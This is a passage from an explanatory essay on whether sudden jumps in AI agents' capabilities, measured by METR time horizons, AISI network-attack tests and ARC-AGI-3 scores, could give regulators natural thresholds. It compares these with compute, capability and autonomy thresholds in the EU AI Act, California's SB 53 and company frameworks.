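Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart, but their result suggests that the chart shows general ability on these tasks more than it shows time. The result also makes the chart's smoothness stronger evidence against a jump, because the smoothness does not depend on the uneven link between time and difficulty.

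The longest tasks in the set currently take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may rise unusually slowly or quickly among longer tasks, so a future leap in horizons could again come from the tasks.

Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. On video-understanding tasks, the time people took was only weakly related to whether models succeeded.

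### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the 50% time horizon, which now acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

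A constant risk of failure per minute gives the same formula as step accuracy, with minutes in place of steps, and it fitted the first METR data about as well as METR's own curve. Ord noticed that people did better than a constant risk would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, and the average may also mix people of different ability.

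In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) argues that time-horizon curves cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. If the risk implied by that drop stayed constant, the rate on four-hour tasks would be 27%, but it is 36%. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with time because the longer tasks that the agent completes are nearly all of the easier kind.

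A 50% average success rate on a group of tasks could mean that a model has an even chance at each task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the others. Two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. A model therefore tends to be either able or unable to do a given task, even though its average success rate over many tasks declines smoothly with task length.

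In Zhao's statistical model, such agreement between attempts points to a risk that rises during a task. The analysis found no significant evidence of a falling risk for any of the AI models, and it found evidence of a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on the source of the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the evidence for a rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models.

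Even the stronger result could be explained in two ways. Errors may accumulate during a task, as they did in the running totals, or longer tasks may become harder faster than their length increases, with no change in the risk of failure during any one task. The second explanation is somewhat more plausible for o3 and GPT-5, two of the five models, because they reason in writing, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. Zhao's analysis also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. AI assistants carried out much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao checked the proofs and results.

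To settle the question, researchers would have to test models on the same task at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each. This would also help them tell whether a sudden increase in the length of tasks a model can complete comes from making fewer mistakes or from recovering better from them.

### Forecasting agents from simpler tests

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the ordinary test scores of models of that time were good predictors of their performance as agents. If agentic capability had appeared in a jump without warning, those scores should have been poor predictors.

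Researchers collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three combined measures captured about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within each family, this first measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, although some families gained more ability than others from the same computation.

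They then used the combined measures to predict how a separate set of models, trained to follow instructions, would score on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to all but the top-scoring tenth of the models. The curve accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, even though these models scored well above the ones used for the fit. Programming tests were especially useful for the prediction.

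The same method made several of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had reported look like smooth S-shaped curves, because the larger number of models filled the gaps between sizes. The rises are still just as steep, but people could have predicted some of them.

The agent forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. They were a limited test, with only one or two models held out on each collection, and agents have since improved enormously. The method also needs a model's scores on other tests, so it shows that agentic capability rises with simpler skills but doesn't predict when a company will release a model with a given level of either.

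A small comparison from 2025 also suggests a gradual rise with size. Research agents with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters scored 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9%. The gain per tenfold increase in size was about 20 percentage points between the first two agents and about 19 between the last two. There is no sign of a steep rise between 4 and 30 billion parameters, though three sizes are too few to rule one out.

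### Two steep rises in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated computer network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. This difference matters for cyberattack risk because an agent that stops halfway hasn't broken into the whole network.

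The two results may still reflect similar step accuracies. If all the steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, an agent that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95.3% of the time and complete the whole attack in about 22% of attempts. Completing three attempts in ten would require a step accuracy of about 96.3%. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the completion rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

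Some steps in real attacks are much harder than others. If most of Opus 4.6's attempts ended at the same obstacle and Mythos Preview could get past it, one new skill would explain the difference. The jump on this network would then be real, but it would appear at a different model on a network without that obstacle.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows an even steeper rise. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the set was released in March 2026, the best score among leading AI models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, less than six months after the release.

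The July score makes this look less like a single leap. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose about 86-fold in the first four months and almost fourfold in the next six weeks. In both periods the odds roughly tripled each month, as they would on a steep S-shaped curve. However, three scores from two companies are weak evidence for any particular curve, and they are ordered by release date rather than scale.

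The harness alone made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working record. This 37-point gap is larger than the 32-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness. If the pass mark were 80%, GPT-6 Astra would fail with the standard harness and pass with the other.

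### A step or a steeper slope

Scores on a single benchmark can rise abruptly because its tasks happen to suit the newest models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which should reduce this effect. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8.

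This is a change of slope, not a jump. At the faster rate, leading models released a month apart would differ by about 1.3 points instead of 0.7. Malo and colleagues note that the intervals around the top models' scores overlap, so these models are hard to tell apart. With a steeper slope, models reach any given score sooner, but there is still no gap between one model and the next where a threshold could be set.

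METR found a second acceleration when it examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the index the company uses. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

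Whether Claude Mythos looks like a jump may depend on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that this account no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and that the data then show faster progress. If he is right, the step appeared only because the public data left out internal models, and a regulator with access to those models would have seen a steadier rise than people without it.

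It is unclear whether either kind of acceleration extends to everyday work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), points to OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks. The length of task that its models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier.

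METR's November update supports part of that criticism. It included tasks that require judgement and whose answers no program can check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A model could therefore cross a steep threshold on tasks that a program can check and still do poorly on tasks that require judgement.

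## Whether a jump would give regulators a non-arbitrary line

Nobody has yet found a clean jump in agentic capability as a whole. If future research finds one, regulators will have to decide whether to put the legal line there. The best reason to do so is that a gap between two groups of systems would settle most disputes about exactly where the line should go.

### Two clusters and a gap

Suppose ten models take the same test of agentic tasks, and five succeed about 5% of the time and five about 90%. A rule that regulates every model scoring above 40% would cover the same five models as a rule with a 60% threshold. If the scores were instead 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, the 40% rule would also cover the models at 45% and 55%.

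A jump in capability would be a good answer to the continuity argument, which holds that whoever draws a line must base it on something other than the systems themselves. An official would still pick the exact number, but the differences between the models would determine which ones fall on each side.

A gap also has practical advantages. It makes test error less likely to put a model on the wrong side of the line. If a model's measured score typically varies by five percentage points around its true score, a model with a true score of 45% has about a 16% chance of scoring above a line at 50%, while a model at 5% has almost no chance. A gap also makes the rule harder to evade, because a developer would have to remove most of a model's ability to get below the line, whereas if models were spread evenly, making one slightly worse could be enough. Regulators also wouldn't have to explain why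 two nearly identical products face different rules.

These advantages last only as long as the gap stays empty. The gap may exist only because nobody has trained a model that falls inside it, and a legal line there would give developers a reason to train one. A gap that comes from how models learn would be more durable, but even it may not be completely empty. A few reinforcement learning runs in the chest game fell between the two clusters.

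The line would also have to be based on test scores. If models of the same size can fall in either cluster, as they did with long addition, a rule based on size would put some models from both clusters on the same side.

### Transitions in gradual evolution

Another argument for natural lines draws on the same evolutionary history as the continuity argument. Some biologists hold that evolution, though mostly slow, has included a few major transitions, changes in organisation that altered what could evolve afterwards. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's examples include the joining of independent genes into chromosomes and the origin of multicellular life.

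Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have applied the idea to consciousness. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) propose that unlimited associative learning marks the transition from non-conscious to conscious life. An animal with this ability can learn that an unfamiliar combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a certain smell, predicts something good or bad, even if the outcome follows after a pause. It can also link learned signals in long chains and quickly revise a signal's value when circumstances change.

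Birch and colleagues believe that these abilities form a natural cluster because they share some mechanisms. To tell two patterns apart, an animal has to remember one while it examines the other, and this kind of memory also helps it learn across a pause. They therefore predict that the abilities develop together as an animal grows, tend to occur together across species, and are impaired together by brain damage. If they are right, gradual evolution could still produce abilities that most species either have or lack as a group.

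They conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have all the elements. But when they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had tested the elements in combination.

Even if the theory is right, it would be of limited help to regulators. It concerns consciousness, and agency is only one of the eight capacities that Birch and colleagues associate with consciousness. They accept that the boundary is vague, with borderline cases. They also treat unlimited associative learning only as positive evidence, so an animal without it might still be conscious. Regulators could use a similar rule to identify AI systems that need oversight, but not to certify the rest as safe.

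Birch and colleagues also say that the marker may not apply to AI. Engineers can design machines one ability at a time, so they might build a system that has open-ended associative learning but few or none of the capacities that accompany it in animals.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, look for transitions in how nervous systems are organised instead of in particular abilities. They identify five types of organisation. A hydra has a nerve net with no centre. A flatworm has a simple brain that passes information mostly one way, from the senses to the muscles. In an insect's brain, information also loops back to earlier stages. Vertebrates and cephalopods have several looping systems that work in parallel and affect one another. Humans can also represent and change how their own brains direct information.

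Loops let a signal stay active, which supports working memory and lets an insect learn relationships between events separated in time. But Barron and colleagues suggest that loops first spread because they save energy, since a small network that runs several times can do the work of a larger one. The first animals to make such a transition might have gained no new abilities at first, but the transition changed the range of abilities their descendants could evolve. They write that major transitions "do not need to be sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic".

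On this view, a natural line can exist without a jump in ability, so a regulator who watched only test scores could miss it. A possible equivalent in AI is the decision to train models on their own attempts through reinforcement learning. Such training might add little at first but make much longer tasks possible later. Legislators could name this kind of change directly in a law. The comparison is limited because a developer can change a training method or remove a harness at any time, while evolution seldom reverses a transition, since newer functions come to depend on it.

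Biologists also disagree about which transitions matter. Barron and colleagues warn against picking the changes that people find most striking, especially those that make humans look special. Ginsburg and Jablonka count five transitions based on kinds of learning. Even Dennett, who saw "no magic moment" in the history of his thermostat, sorts creatures into four kinds: those that adapt only through natural selection, those that also learn by conditioning, those that also try out actions in an internal model, and those that add language and learning from others. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) argues for widening the concept to cover biological units at every level of organisation. Because biologists have proposed several natural lines, a regulator would still have to choose one.

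### A jump in ability need not be a jump in harm

A real boundary may also be irrelevant to the law's purpose. Researchers have documented in detail how small language models suddenly learn to copy text, but no legislature has a reason to regulate that ability.

Even for a dangerous ability, the effect of a jump depends on how many times an attacker can try. If a new model raises an attack's success rate from 5% to 90%, an attacker who gets only one attempt becomes 18 times as likely to succeed. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and needs only one success already had a 99.4% chance with the old model, so the new one makes little difference. Over 100 attempts, the chance of a breach passes 50% when the model's success rate is only about 0.7%. A regulatory line between 5% and 90% would therefore come far too late for attacks that can be repeated this often, even though the jump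 makes it a natural place to draw one.

The potential for harm can also jump without any change in ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's potential impact from 0 to 5, according to how much it can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with comprehensive control over a simulation. They contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. The same model could run both, and the difference in possible damage would come entirely from the permissions people gave it.

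There is good reason to regulate ability, particularly when anyone can download the model. Ability limits the damage a system can do whatever its permissions, and lawmakers often have to act before they know how people will use a model. A defender of natural thresholds could cite both points, but neither shows that regulation should start where ability jumps.

### Which ability should count

Suppose planning, tool use and persistence jumped at training budgets of 1, 10 and 100 units, respectively. A rule covering models with any of these abilities would start at 1 unit, while a rule covering only models with all three would start at 100. The jumps would not give regulators a reason to choose one threshold over the other.

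The nature of the harm might give a regulator a reason to choose one jump over another. If an attack needs all three abilities, a model cannot carry it out until it has the last of them, so the regulator could set the threshold at the jump where that ability appears. But a harness can make up for some weaknesses, such as by restarting a model that stops too early. A model that lacks persistence might then complete the attack, and the threshold would move to an earlier jump.

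Researchers could check whether these abilities form a natural cluster by adapting the tests Birch and colleagues propose for animals. They would look at whether the abilities appear together during training and whether disabling one impairs the others. Existing evidence is mixed. Ruan and colleagues found that one combined measure captures most of the variation in ordinary test scores, which suggests that many skills rise together. But in tests by Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues, larger models generally solved more problems yet were less inclined to look for a tool.

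### Models that cross the line later

A model can cross the line after a regulator has classified it. Tool-R0's extra training roughly doubled one small model's tool-calling score, and a better harness can raise a score without any training. If a new harness lifts some existing models from 5% to 50%, the gap between the clusters begins to fill.

Regulators could reduce this problem by testing each model with the best harness and additional training available. They would still need to leave a margin for techniques not yet invented, and a wide gap between low and high scores makes that easier. If models cluster at 5% and 90%, a line at 20% sorts the current models as well as a line at 50%. It would also catch more of the models that improve later, provided someone retests them.

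### Too late for a warning

A jump that makes a line easy to draw can also leave regulators little time to prepare. Suppose a regulator plans to act when the best model scores 60%. If scores climb from 5% to 20%, 35% and then 50%, the regulator can see the line approaching. If they go straight from 5% to 90%, the regulator gets no warning before a model crosses it. CSET warns that sudden, unpredicted gains in dangerous abilities could create threats before protections are in place. It adds that people cannot predict an ability they did not think to measure.

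Testing before release would still help, because a developer can withhold a finished model, but such testing would come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

Some jumps might be predictable. In the chest game, the expected number of successful groups gave the odds of take-off in advance. If a similar count worked for dangerous abilities in large models, regulators could require protections once the count reached a certain level. They would be drawing the line on a quantity that changes gradually and justifying it by the jump that quantity predicts.

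### Harms that require the whole task

Some harms, such as a fraudulent payment, happen only if an agent completes the task. For these harms, completed tasks may be the right thing to count even if the underlying skill improves gradually. CSET similarly argues that a model that nearly completes a task is little more useful than one that fails outright.

One of the five tests for a usable threshold is that a jump should still appear when the scoring method changes. That test is weaker when the harm is all or nothing, because a score that gives partial credit can then measure danger less accurately than a pass-or-fail score, even if it measures skill better.

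Schaeffer and colleagues argued only that gradual improvement could explain many of the sudden jumps in scores. The number of dangerous tasks that models complete could still rise suddenly. Lawmakers can easily miss this distinction. CSET reports that, after their paper appeared, the US House Science Committee described the earlier work on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

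An attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated network takes 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attack, a model's chance of success would rise from 10% to 90% as its accuracy on each step rose from 93.1% to 99.7%. Accuracy might improve smoothly over that range, but the danger would increase greatly, which is a good reason to put a line there.

That reason depends on the target as well as the model. If defenders doubled the number of steps from 32 to 64, a model with a 50% chance of breaking in would then have a 25% chance. The accuracy per step needed for a 50% chance would rise from 97.9% to 98.9%, so the threshold would move even though no model had changed.

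A line of this kind is not natural, because its position depends on what people want to prevent and how well they defend themselves, but it is relevant, which matters more to a regulator. A supporter of the continuity argument could accept it, since doing so doesn't require believing that only the systems on one side are agents.

But an agent can do many kinds of harm without finishing the whole task. One that gets halfway through a network may already have copied passwords, and a skilled person could take over where it stopped. In a 32-step attack, the agent needs to manage only the first 16 steps if a person can do the rest.

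In other cases, the danger is that a model improves what people can already do. In a RAND experiment described by CSET, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The models, which are now old, did not seem to help. If they had, the plans would have been better, but there is no obvious point at which a plan becomes good enough to be dangerous.

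### A good reason for a line on a continuum

Costs and benefits can justify a line even where the systems on either side are almost identical. The continuity argument depends on the opposite assumption, that a line is arbitrary if its justification comes from outside the systems it divides.

Suppose, for example, that regulating a model costs €5 million and prevents harm worth €100 million times the square of its test score, which runs from 0 to 1. At a score of 0.1, regulation prevents €1 million of harm, less than it costs. At 0.5, it prevents €25 million. Costs and benefits are equal at about 0.22, so the rule should start there, even though models don't change abruptly at that score.

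A small error in placing the line would do little damage even on a continuum, because the costs and benefits of regulating the affected models nearly cancel out. If the rule started at 0.25 instead, it would leave out a model that scores 0.24, but regulating that model would have brought a net benefit of less than €1 million. A small error within a gap between clusters would affect no models.

Medicine and banking already rely on cutoffs on continuous scales. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of body mass index, for which doctors set cutoffs of 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese". Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cutoff for a loan as the economy and their appetite for risk change.

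Lenders can adjust what counts as a "good" customer. Engin and Hand cite work by Kelly and colleagues on the choice between an ideal definition that is hard to predict and a slightly different one that is easier to predict. AI regulators face the same choice. They care whether a model can cause serious harm, but that is hard to test. A score on a set of hacking tasks is a less complete measure of danger but much easier to check.

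The main weakness of this approach is that nobody has reliable estimates of how much harm advanced agents will do, so reasonable people will choose different lines. The choice can matter a great deal. Engin and Hand note that changes to the diagnostic threshold for autism in 1987 and 1994 directly affected how many people received a diagnosis. Estimates of cost and benefit may narrow the choice to a range, within which convention or compromise would settle the number. That number would still be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be easier to justify than one outside the range.

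Regulators can revise a line as they learn more. Engin and Hand recommend this but warn that frequent changes would leave companies unable to plan. They compare such changes to fitting a statistical model to random noise as if it were a real pattern.

### The lines already in use

Laws, company policies and research proposals already draw lines between AI systems. The stated justifications for these lines are based on estimates of ability, possible harm or human control, and none depends on an observed jump in capability.

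| Scheme | What determines the category | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Computation approximates ability |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for developers with high revenue | Very large models could contribute to catastrophes |
| OpenAI's cyber levels | The attacks a model could carry out or make easier | Severity of the possible harm |
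| Graded autonomy schemes | The user's role, or the actions open to the system | Amount of human control and ease of undoing mistakes |

### Computation thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, puts models with "high-impact capabilities" in this category. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

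The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* treats computation as one of several ways to approximate a model's capabilities. It describes an initial compute threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and it does not mention a jump in capability. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard, unlike a fixed natural threshold, rises as the leading models improve.

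If a dangerous ability appeared at a fixed level of skill, regulators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, because better training methods would let developers reach that level with less and less computation. With a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a jump that first occurred at 10²⁵ operations would occur at about 4 × 10²³ three years later.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

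In early 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The July amendments left the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

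The surge that Son and colleagues reported near 2 × 10²⁵ operations gives the EU's figure little support, because the surge's position is doubtful. The EU also did not base its figure on their results, which they published after it adopted the Act in 2024.

The Commission's power to designate models is more closely related to agency. The factors it can consider include a model's autonomy and access to tools, as well as its training data and number of users. The AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Act does not set a score at which either becomes decisive, so the Commission has to use its judgement. A provider can ask it to reconsider.

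The EU could also measure capabilities directly. One of the reports in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from many benchmarks into a few measures, much as Ruan and colleagues did. This approach would depend less on how efficiently developers train their models. But in Ruan and colleagues' data, the main combined measure rose gradually with computation, so regulators would probably still have to choose a cutoff.

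California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. The California law is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The number of operations is only a rough guide to whether a model could contribute to such an incident.

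A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's line and below California's. The two lines would probably not differ by a factor of ten if there were an obvious natural boundary. The revenue threshold does not describe the model, and is presumably meant to place the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them.

### Company capability levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels by what a model could do or help someone do. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

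These definitions suit harms that require a complete attack, and they don't depend on a jump in capability. A model that meets the definition belongs in the category whether the previous model nearly met it or fell far short.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and named its first Critical model that September. Precaution can be reasonable even when a model is probably below the line. If failing to restrict a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restriction is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

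The definitions are still open to interpretation. OpenAI decides what counts as "well-defended" and how many systems are "many" when it assesses its own products, and it can also change the framework.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) note in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that Anthropic's policy at the time associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with "significantly higher risk". But they argue that autonomy need not increase with ability, because developers can choose how much independence to give an agent.

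### Grading autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and asks the agent for help. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant and then an approver, and at the highest level the user only observes. Even a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every action, and an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs continuously without supervision. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify an agent's level.

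Such a scheme can provide a sharp line without any jump in ability, because the software either makes the agent wait for approval before it acts or does not. A regulator can check this more easily than whether a model has become a capable planner.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines these levels with a separate five-level scale for what the system can access and do. The top two levels of that scale differ in how hard an action is to undo. At the fourth, an agent might create a draft case note that an official can correct. At the fifth, it might submit a final document that people can reverse only through a formal cancellation or appeal. How hard an action is to undo varies by degree, but many computer systems already separate saving a draft from submitting it, so there is often a clear place to draw the line.

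Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent can do, the more supervision it needs. An agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries can work largely alone, because it cannot change any official record. An agent that files contracts without approval would be much harder to justify.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer several levels to a single line. They adapt the levels used for self-driving cars into six levels of autonomy, from none to full, so that oversight can increase with each one. Having several levels also makes borderline errors less serious. If a single line separates no duties from duties that cost €5 million, putting a system on the wrong side is a €5 million mistake. If the same duties are phased in over five equal steps, an error of one level costs €1 million.

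These schemes are less reliable if people don't use a system as its designers intended. Engin and Hand point out that human reviewers may face so many opaque recommendations that their oversight becomes superficial. They also describe credit-scoring tools that lenders classified as "decision support" but that came to determine decisions because staff increasingly deferred to them. Similarly, an agent could still be classified at the approver level while its user approves everything without reading it. To detect this, a regulator would have to examine how people use the agent as well as how its developer designed it.
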